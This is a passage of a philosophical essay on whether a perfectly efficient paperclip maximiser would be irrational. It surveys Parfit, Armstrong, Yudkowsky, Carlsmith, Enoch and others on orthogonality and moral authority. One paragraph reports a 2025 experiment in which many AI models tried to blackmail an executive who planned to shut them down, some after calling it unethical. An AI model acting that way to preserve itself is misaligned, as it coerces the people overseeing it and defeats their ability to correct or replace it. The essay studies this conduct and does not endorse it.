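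### Pain on a Tuesday

The philosopher Derek Parfit tried to show more directly that an aim can be irrational in itself. He imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows how much it will hurt and that he is the one who will suffer, so he isn't mistaken about any fact. Parfit still thought him irrational. If he is, other aims might be irrational too, such as preferring paperclips to the lives of a whole town.

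The philosopher Sharon Street responded by filling in the details of the character, one version of whom she calls Hortense. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel. So she has to arrange to be forced, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she seems more like someone who changes her goals twice a week than someone with one odd goal. Her trouble seems to be incoherence, and we can say this without claiming that any aim is irrational in itself.

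Street's other version, in which indifference to future Tuesdays makes sense, is coherent. This creature has a strange evolutionary history that makes him perfectly calm about pain every seventh day, like a monk walking on hot coals. But as Chappell points out in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), his indifference makes sense because he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. Chappell asks us to imagine a man whose experiences are the same all week and who discounts Tuesdays as such. He must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, when he will have been brainwashed to believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on the real Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

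Street thinks that what matters to an agent depends on the values it starts with, so an ideally coherent eccentric could be very alien to us without making any mistake. Chappell's example tests this view well, because the man in it is coherent but many people will still think something is wrong with his aim.

But Clippy is very different from this man, who already cares about his pain on six days of the week and can't justify making an exception for the seventh. Clippy's goal has no such exception. A closer parallel would be an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible but didn't count any made on a Tuesday. To conclude that Clippy is irrational, we also have to think that other people's pain and death give a reason to an agent that has never cared about them. Someone could agree with Parfit about the Tuesdays but reject this further claim.

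### Can it be clever without being rational?

In reply to Parfit, Bostrom suggests that the man could be perfect at choosing means to his ends, and therefore very intelligent, even if he lacked a sensitivity to "objective reason" that full rationality might require. Bostrom doesn't have to defend the man's aim, because the orthogonality thesis concerns only intelligence. Armstrong makes this explicit in *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he defines intelligence as efficiency, the ability to achieve goals in varied situations, and sets aside the debate over moral realism. He thinks the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and one that takes twenty years to check what its goal is won't achieve much. He therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any goal other than ones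 like these.

Anyone who denies this about paperclips has to say that no efficient agent with that goal could exist. It would follow that a society with huge resources and a million years couldn't design one, and that a rich society that badly wanted paperclips couldn't pursue them efficiently itself. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with aliens who offer to pay us a million dollars for every paperclip. We could work out how to make lots of them without special difficulty, and we would remember to eat and do scientific research along the way. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning without being paid.

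Armstrong's argument about oracles is harder to resist. His oracle is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connect one to an agent of ordinary intelligence that wants paperclips. The agent asks how many paperclips each of its options would produce and picks the option with the highest number. Together, they form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Even if the oracle had excellent moral opinions, they would make no difference as long as it answered the questions. So anyone who thinks that every superintelligence must behave morally has to say that nobody could build an oracle that would keep answering such questions.

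Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved his thesis for machines that people could build. But even if he had proved it, Smith, Korsgaard and Parfit could accept it, because their claims are about fully rational agents. They can allow that an agent with a bad aim might be brilliant at planning. They would reject only the inference from "Clippy is extremely efficient" to "Clippy is fully rational".

Imagining a paperclip maximiser that outwits everyone doesn't show that a fully rational agent could fail to care about morality. We can also imagine a mathematician announcing that she has found the largest prime number, even though there is provably no such number. Likewise, we can describe a paperclip maximiser as fully rational without knowing whether the description is consistent. To find out, we need an argument about what rationality requires.

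Yudkowsky thinks that for practical purposes it doesn't matter whether we call an agent's ends reasonable. An agent that can build a structure around a star to capture its energy is just as powerful either way. That is a good reason for engineers not to worry about the word, but it does matter if we want to know whether Clippy is making a mistake.

Rationalists would really disagree with Armstrong and Yudkowsky if they thought that irrational aims made an agent less capable. Perhaps Clippy could keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and the same defect damaged its thinking about other things. Yudkowsky accepts that this would refute the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which a paperclip maximiser need not be twisted or inefficient in any way. But it isn't clear why Clippy would need such a defect, since it can notice that paperclips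 are pointless by the residents' standards and still keep making them.

### What counts as a paperclip?

Petersen argues that a superintelligence with the job of making paperclips might reason its way to ethics, because "make as many paperclips as possible" isn't yet a definite goal. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or simulated paperclips, or clips 20 nanometres long, which couldn't hold ordinary paper. It also doesn't specify whether a paperclip counts if nobody could ever use it because all the people and paper have been turned into paperclips too. If only usable ones count, the machine is much less dangerous.

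His argument has six main steps:

1. Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.
2. It can't test its answers against some further goal, because that would then be its real final goal. It has to look for whatever answer makes its beliefs and aims most coherent.
3. A coherent agent has to be able to count on its future selves to pursue the same goal.
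4. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. What unites them is a shared goal, which Bostrom calls a "teleological thread".
5. The thread also runs backwards, to the people who designed the machine. So it should interpret its goal by asking why they wanted paperclips, and it will conclude that they wanted useful ones.
6. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's either. The machine therefore has to reconcile all of them, and doing so is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

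Petersen needs the last step because the designer might really want everyone turned into paperclips.

He admits that the argument may not apply to a machine with a simple goal. If its makers specified the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip precisely enough, it would have nothing left to interpret. A machine might also settle the unclear cases without considering anyone's intentions. If its training left it with a mechanism that scores tiny clips highly and staples at zero, it could just act on those scores, however odd they seem to us.

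The fifth step is the least convincing. Clippy wants its successors to pursue paperclips because this will lead to more paperclips. It has no similar reason to change its own goal to match its designers' wishes, since that would lead to fewer. Similarly, humans enjoy sex partly because ancestors who enjoyed it left more descendants, but people who learn this don't usually conclude that they ought to give up contraception.

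Petersen is right that copying and editing would make it hard to say where one agent ends and another begins. But a designer who wants something to hold her papers together and a machine that would turn the papers into paperclips still plainly want different things.

Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and notes that his claims are less plausible together than separately. For comparison, six independent claims that were each 82 per cent likely would have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true. Even if his argument succeeded, it would show only that a machine told to make paperclips would probably not turn into Clippy, and not whether a Clippy that did exist would be irrational.

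### Would it discover morality as it discovers mathematics?

Some moral realists expect a capable AI to discover moral facts much as it would discover mathematical ones. An AI that could take over the world would have to understand calculus, and it would know that there are no married bachelors. Nobody can see or touch such facts, so an AI that learns them by reasoning might learn moral facts the same way. Humans seem to have done something similar. Our brains evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but we can use them to see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. It would be surprising if a much better reasoner than us could think well about everything except whether paperclips are worth making.

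If there are moral facts, this is a decent reason to expect a superintelligence to know them, but the comparison with mathematics isn't perfect. We can often show that a false mathematical claim leads to a contradiction, whereas Caligula's values don't seem to contradict anything. If many different sets of values are coherent, an agent that only makes its views more coherent may end up with whichever set is closest to where it started. The realist can answer that good reasoning also lets us grasp truths that our earlier views didn't contain. This may be right, but we would still need to explain how reasoning does this and why it would work for an agent that started out like Clippy.

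Even if the argument did work, it would only show that Clippy would know moral truths. To show that Clippy would also put out the furnaces, the realist needs another premise, that a rational agent wants whatever it recognises as worth pursuing. Rationalists accept this premise, but we can't draw it from mathematics, because knowing a mathematical truth doesn't commit anyone to wanting anything.

Some people who expect AI to discover morality point out that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could already discuss it as coherently as other subjects. But models don't always act on what they say. In 2025, researchers working with the AI company Anthropic put sixteen models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him, and some had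 acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical. Those models looked like the knower, but they may only have been repeating what people say about blackmail, as the predictor could. We learn very little about ideal rationality from the experiment, because nobody thinks the models were fully rational. A rationalist can say the same about them as about a person who admits that cheating is wrong and cheats anyway. If every model had refused, that wouldn't have helped the rationalist much either, because developers train their models to refuse such things.

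## If the paperclip maximiser makes no mistake, what authority does our morality have?

If the rationalists are wrong, Clippy can melt the town without making any mistake of fact, logic or planning. Yudkowsky thinks the residents can still truly say that it is acting wrongly, because "wrong" gets its meaning from the fixed question that humans ask. But Clippy could give the same theory with "clippy-should" in place of "should". It could say that "clippy-should" refers to a fixed question about paperclips and that the residents are asking a different question. It could say that if the residents understood the word, they would accept the correct answers about what they clippy-should do, but wouldn't care. It could add that sparing the town would still be clippy-wrong even if somebody rewired every copy of Clippy to love towns. If Yudkowsky's version is true, so is this one. So when the residents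 say that they are right and Clippy isn't, they may be telling us only whose standard they are using.

### What is special about our standard?

Roko made a version of this objection in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. Toby Ord had pointed out that 56.3 per cent of philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while people on LessWrong dismissed it almost entirely. Roko thought that most of these realists claimed very little. A strong realist would predict that nearly all beings with enough computing power and scientific knowledge would agree about what to do with the universe, and would help one another do it. Yudkowsky does not predict this. Roko pictured Yudkowsky's theory as a long list of criteria for goodness. Aliens have no reason to have the same list, and they wouldn't change theirs if they learned how we got ours. Roko concluded that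 once every testable claim to special status has failed, all that remains is a "Grand Badge Of Authority" that some people like to pin on their own values.

Another commenter accepted that "right" would still refer to the same thing if humans changed, but thought the theory could still be accused of chauvinism. Of all the standards a mind could follow, Yudkowsky had picked one because he looked at human brains and liked what he found. We prefer one thing and the babyeaters prefer another, so why should we do what *we* prefer? The commenter thought the correct answer was "because that's what we prefer". People dislike this answer, perhaps because two human cultures with different values could use it to justify trampling on each other.

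Yudkowsky gave a different answer: "Because children shouldn't die, they should live and be happy and have fun." This answer mentions neither humans nor their preferences. He also denied that ordinary people believe in anything grander. In his view, they think it is wrong to sneak into Jane's tent and steal her water-gourd, without believing that some ineffable stuff makes murder wrong and that a change in the stuff could make murder right while the murder itself stayed the same.

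This is a good answer for someone who wants a reason to save children, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know why that reason counts for more than Clippy's. Clippy can say that idle steel clippy-should become paperclips, and that claim doesn't mention Clippy or its preferences either. Yudkowsky's defenders would ask what "counts for more" means here. If it means "is morally more important", the reason to save children easily counts for more, but if it means "leads to more paperclips", Clippy's reason does. One reader complained that this argument goes in a very small circle, because it uses morality to show that we ought to care about morality.

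Another reader argued that we seem to have been extremely lucky to evolve to care about what is actually right, since on Yudkowsky's theory eating babies would have been wrong even if humans had evolved to value it. Yudkowsky denied that it was luck, and his theory does explain the match. "Right" got its referent from what we care about, so the match is no more surprising than the fact that the old standard metre bar in Paris was a metre long. But the same explanation works for Clippy and clippy-should, and neither match is a sign of insight. One critic objected that if the word gets its meaning this way, anyone can know without investigation that their own most basic values are right, which seems too easy.

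### Speaking in character

A commenter in the same thread complained that Yudkowsky's writings on metaethics (the study of what moral claims are) are "written in character (as a human)". On this view, a theory of moral language should describe humans, babyeaters and Clippy from the outside, as a linguist describes English and Welsh, but Yudkowsky uses "right" in his theory just as he would in everyday life. The commenter thought that "there is one objective value system" and "there is one for each agent" could even mean the same thing, because a person speaking in character will say that there is one, his own.

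Someone replied that people always write from their own moral point of view, so a theorist who gives "morality" a new, neutral meaning is no longer talking about morality. The critics answered that we can discuss a language without adopting it, and that a definition needn't assume what is in dispute.

Both sides seem partly right, because they want the theory for different purposes. Neutral terms are enough to explain why Clippy and the residents act as they do, and the explanation will treat them alike. But a resident who has finished this explanation still has to decide whether to block the road, and she needs some standard to decide by, just as a linguist who has described both English and Welsh still needs to use some language to order lunch.

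We also rely on our own standards when we reason about evidence. A weather forecaster can use only her own ways of reasoning to check whether past weather is a guide to tomorrow's, and she gives no weight to the crazy expectations of Chappell's agent. So the residents' judgement isn't discredited just because they judge Clippy by their own standard. However, the forecaster thinks the agent is wrong about tomorrow's weather, which will be the same for both of them, and the residents and Clippy have no agreed equivalent of that. The comparison defends the residents' use of their own standard, but doesn't show that it has any authority over Clippy.

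### "Stop"

In an essay about what this kind of authority might be, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a broad family of views that he calls subjectivist. On these views, what you should do depends on what you would care about if you understood everything and had thought it all through, and no "value reality" supports your values or Clippy's. Suppose you both find an empty planet. You want to fill it with flourishing people, Clippy wants to fill it with paperclips, and neither of you will share, trade or compromise. From an impartial point of view, the subjectivist has to treat your war with Clippy like a war between Clippy and a staple maximiser.

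Carlsmith finds several versions of this view plausible, but he is troubled by how it handles cruelty. He imagines some bored men who go looking for a homeless man they find ugly, knock him down and beat him for fun. Someone who came across them might say "Stop," and feel that she had the standing to demand it whether or not they listened. She would be doing more than threatening them, or telling them that she or the victim dislikes what they are doing, or that they would regret it if they understood better.

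To explain the difference, Carlsmith borrows from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who uses Thomas Hobbes's distinction between counsel and command. If a man is standing on your foot, you can counsel him to move by telling him that the world would then be better by his own standards. You can also command him to get off, which you normally have the authority to do. But if Bob refuses chemotherapy that he would want on reflection, he is making a terrible mistake, but that alone doesn't give you the authority to order him to have it.

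A paperclip maximiser that makes no mistake is a problem for subjectivists who condemn people by finding mistakes in their thinking. One such subjectivist told Carlsmith that the Nazis really wanted physical and emotional security, and were pursuing it in a very confused way. Even if she was right, pointing out their confusion would be advising them rather than condemning them. Our condemnation doesn't seem to depend on their being confused. A coherent Caligula who wanted only suffering would have no such confusion to correct.

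Moral realism doesn't automatically give our morality more authority. Suppose the universe contains a true ranking of outcomes that puts more pleasure above less. You happen to want pleasure and Clippy happens to want paperclips, so you are fighting for the true values. You can tell Clippy that it is maximising the wrong thing, but Carlsmith points out that this is still only information, like telling Bob about the chemotherapy. The ranking doesn't give you the standing to demand that Clippy produce pleasure.

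A realist can answer that the moral truths include more than a ranking. Perhaps one of them is that a person under attack may demand that his attackers stop. This would cover the men in the alley, and it is probably closer to what most people think they are appealing to. But it adds authority to the theory as a further truth without explaining it. A subjectivist might equally say that we care both about people's standing to make such demands and about how much they suffer.

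Carlsmith tentatively suggests that some authority comes from cooperation. Agents who want very different things have reason to support norms that let them avoid ruinous conflict and pursue their own ends. Someone who tells the men to stop is holding them to these norms and treating them as members of a community rather than as a force of nature.

Whether the suggestion works for Clippy depends on how strong Clippy is. Suppose the empty planet has metal for 10 billion paperclips, and a war would ruin 40 per cent of it. If Clippy has an even chance of winning, it can expect 3 billion paperclips from fighting and 5 billion from taking half the planet, so it has a good reason to support a norm of sharing. If its chance of winning is 90 per cent, it can expect 5.4 billion from fighting, and it no longer has that reason. Carlsmith suggests that we might judge norms from behind a veil of ignorance,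 as though nobody knew which side they were on. An agent equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker party would expect only 3 billion from fighting, and would choose to share. But Clippy knows which side it is on, and a small town has little to bargain with.

Carlsmith admits that the suggestion doesn't capture his reaction to the beating either. His reaction feels closer to God roaring in anger. That feeling seems to be about something real, but he thinks no such thing probably exists, and he doesn't want to pretend otherwise.

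### What if we ought to make helium?

People who find subjectivism disappointing often want a moral truth that doesn't depend on anybody's concerns. In another essay, Carlsmith asks whether they would like such a truth if they found it. If it is independent of us, it could turn out that we ought above all to maximise helium. Future philosophers might prove this, and everybody might understand the proof but still feel no urge to make helium. Aliens who cared about helium would be appalled to see us wasting our time on love and play.

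We would then be in the knower's position. The aliens would explain the moral fact to us, and we would understand it perfectly but act as before.

Carlsmith compares three views. He calls a view "internalist" if it holds that fully understanding reality would always bring your concerns into line with what you should do. The last column applies each view to the helium case.

| View | What should Clippy do? | What would Clippy want if it understood everything? | Could we understand everything and still not care about what we should do? |
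|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | Whatever the independent truth requires, such as promoting flourishing | Paperclips | Yes |
| Internalist realism | Whatever the independent truth requires | Whatever the independent truth requires | No, because understanding would change us |
| Internalist anti-realism | Make paperclips | Paperclips | No, because what we should do depends on what we would then care about |

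Carlsmith finds internalist realism the most intuitively appealing view. On this view, mature civilisations from all over the galaxy would meet and find that they had come to love the same things. But he finds it hard to see what sort of fact could change the desires of anyone who fully understood it, whatever they wanted before. Anti-realism avoids this difficulty, but Carlsmith thinks subjectivists lose the hope of showing that Clippy is mistaken about its basic reasons, even if they adjust what "should" means for different speakers.

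Carlsmith finds the distinction between externalist realism and the two internalist views more important in his own life than the one between realism and anti-realism, which most people who argue about metaethics treat as the important one. He imagines waking up in Hell, where demons tell him that God wills his imprisonment and that he mustn't try to escape. On either internalist view, he can be confident that he would wholeheartedly endorse whatever he ought to do if he understood the situation, but on the externalist view, it might be right for him to stay in his cell and he might never be able to see why, however wise he became.

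A Christian reader commented on the essay that externalist realism was still his favourite theory. If he learned that he should promote helium, he would conclude that his wiring was faulty and try to repair it. Carlsmith thought this a sensible response, but still found it odd that somebody could understand everything about reality and be unable to see what was good about helium.

The residents would be glad if Clippy took the same attitude. But the reader can plan to repair himself only because he already wants to do what he should, whatever that turns out to be, and Clippy lacks that desire.

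A realist may object that the helium story is unfair, because if basic moral truths are necessary, like those of arithmetic, helium could never have been valuable. That objection seems reasonable, but our evidence that suffering matters and helium doesn't comes largely from intuitions closely tied to what humans care about. The more independent of human concerns the realist takes moral truth to be, the harder it is to explain why those intuitions should be a guide to it.

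### Did Clippy speak truly?

Another reader thought an anti-realist could avoid saying that Clippy should make paperclips. He proposed that "Clippy should spare the town" means roughly "The moral theory I endorse tells Clippy to spare the town, and hooray for that theory." He used "moral theory" to mean a part of the speaker's preferences with certain features, such as being about how to treat others and not depending on the details of the speaker's own life. A resident can then say that Clippy should spare the town, whatever Clippy wants.

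Carlsmith asked a reader whether "I should create flourishing" was true when the reader said it, or whether it was neither true nor false. The reader chose the second answer. The sentence partly states that his theory endorses creating flourishing, which can be true, but it is also partly a cheer, which can't be. So if Clippy says "I should make paperclips", the reader needn't agree that this is true, even from Clippy's perspective. He pointed out that agreeing that Clippy wants to make paperclips feels very different from agreeing that it was *right* when it said it should make them.

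The reader's proposal explains this feeling well, but it also means he can't call his own moral claims true. Other expressivists think they can avoid this consequence. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn holds that an expressivist may say everything that ordinary moralists say. If "It is true that Clippy should spare the town" merely repeats and endorses "Clippy should spare the town", then a resident who is against the melting can say both, and can refuse to say that Clippy should make the paperclips or that this is true.

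A subjectivist who thinks that "should" states a fact about the speaker's standard has to concede more, because he must grant that Clippy, speaking its own language, said something true. This concession may be smaller than it sounds, since a householder can grant that a burglar spoke truly when he called her windows easy to force without agreeing that he should force them. People are probably bothered because, whatever else the subjectivist says against Clippy, Clippy could say the same against him using its own word.

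Carlsmith doubted that it made much difference whether Clippy had a moral theory. We could imagine a Clippy that moralised about paperclips and applied its principle to everyone. The reader agreed that such a Clippy would seem more like us, but hoped that we could reason with it, for instance by asking whether *it* would want to be in pain. That might work on many humans, but it wouldn't work on an agent that would happily go into the furnace to make more paperclips.

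### Should the residents toss a coin?

David Enoch, who contrasted the choice between tennis and a film with disputes about facts, thinks that views like these have unacceptable moral consequences. He is a realist who believes in moral truths over and above all the natural facts, and he develops the argument in *How Objectivity Matters* and in a later book:

1. When two people have to act together and merely want different things, neither may insist on getting their way. They should settle the matter impartially.
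2. If moral judgements come down to our own attitudes, then a moral conflict is just a case of two people wanting different things.
3. So if you think it wrong to cause dogs serious pain, I don't, and we have to agree on a plan, you ought to accept a coin toss.
4. But you may stand firm.
5. So moral judgements don't come down to our own attitudes.

Enoch allows that not every clash of preferences calls for compromise, and his claim about standing firm doesn't cover cases where doing so would be disastrous.

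If subjectivism required the residents to toss a coin for the school, that would be an excellent reason to reject it. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt that it does. They point out that many clashes between mere preferences create no pressure to compromise. If you want to eat Brussels sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you needn't mix the two. The pressure in the tennis case may arise because both people want above all to spend the afternoon together.

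They also think that whether we may stand firm depends on how much is at stake, not on whether the conflict is a moral one. Suppose two friends are planning an afternoon of volunteering and disagree about whether it is morally better to help amateur film-makers or to teach tennis to troubled teenagers. This is a moral disagreement, but it would be unreasonable for either to refuse to compromise. Now suppose I want to torture a dog for fun and you would rather play tennis. You should refuse to settle this by tossing a coin, even if I agree that torture is wrong and still want to do it. Enoch can't dismiss this version as impossible, because he rejects motivational internalism.

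That last case fits the knower, which has no moral disagreement with the residents. If people were entitled to stand firm because of moral disagreement, the residents would lose that right as soon as Clippy came to agree with them. Enoch could reply that the moral truth itself entitles them to stand firm, whatever Clippy thinks. But a subjectivist can point to the children in the school, and it isn't obvious that the residents need any further reason to refuse the coin.

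Much depends on whether a subjectivist or an expressivist can say that the children's lives are important, and not just important to the residents. Manne and Sobel leave this open. Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, tries to do without that claim. He describes a kind of concern that differs psychologically from a taste for tennis, because people endorse it on reflection, resist losing it, give it great weight, and hope to bring others to share it. If two nations both have such a concern about a small island in the river between them, each may refuse to toss a coin for the island, even if no independent truth settles who has the better claim. Sinclair thinks expressivists can treat moral attitudes the same way.

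This protects the residents, but it may also protect Clippy, which endorses its goal on reflection, would resist losing it, cares about nothing else, and would be pleased to convert the whole town. Sinclair lets both nations stand firm in the river case. He presumably wouldn't let Clippy do so, and he doesn't have to, because he claims only that such concerns *sometimes* entitle people to stand firm, and he regards this as a moral claim in its own right. An expressivist resident can let a neighbouring country stand firm and refuse Clippy the same permission because of what Clippy would do to the children. Blackburn similarly holds that cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims, even though our responses explain why we call it wrong.

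Yudkowsky said much the same about saving children, which raises the same suspicion that Clippy could refuse the residents permission in its own terms. A reviewer of Enoch's book, *Taking Morality Seriously*, offers another reply, that what counts as an impartial solution depends on whether the conflict is a moral one. Everyone's interests count, at least presumptively. In the town's case, fairness might then require weighing the interests of everyone who would burn, rather than flipping a coin between the residents and Clippy. But somebody has to decide whether Clippy's interest in paperclips should be weighed too, and Clippy would count only the paperclips.

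A realist can say that one of these ways of counting is correct, no matter who is counting. Subjectivists and expressivists can't say this in quite the sense the realist intends, and for many people that is a real loss. But Enoch's argument doesn't show that the realist's claim is true, since the residents can refuse the coin without relying on that claim. Hearing the claim also wouldn't make Clippy put out the furnaces.
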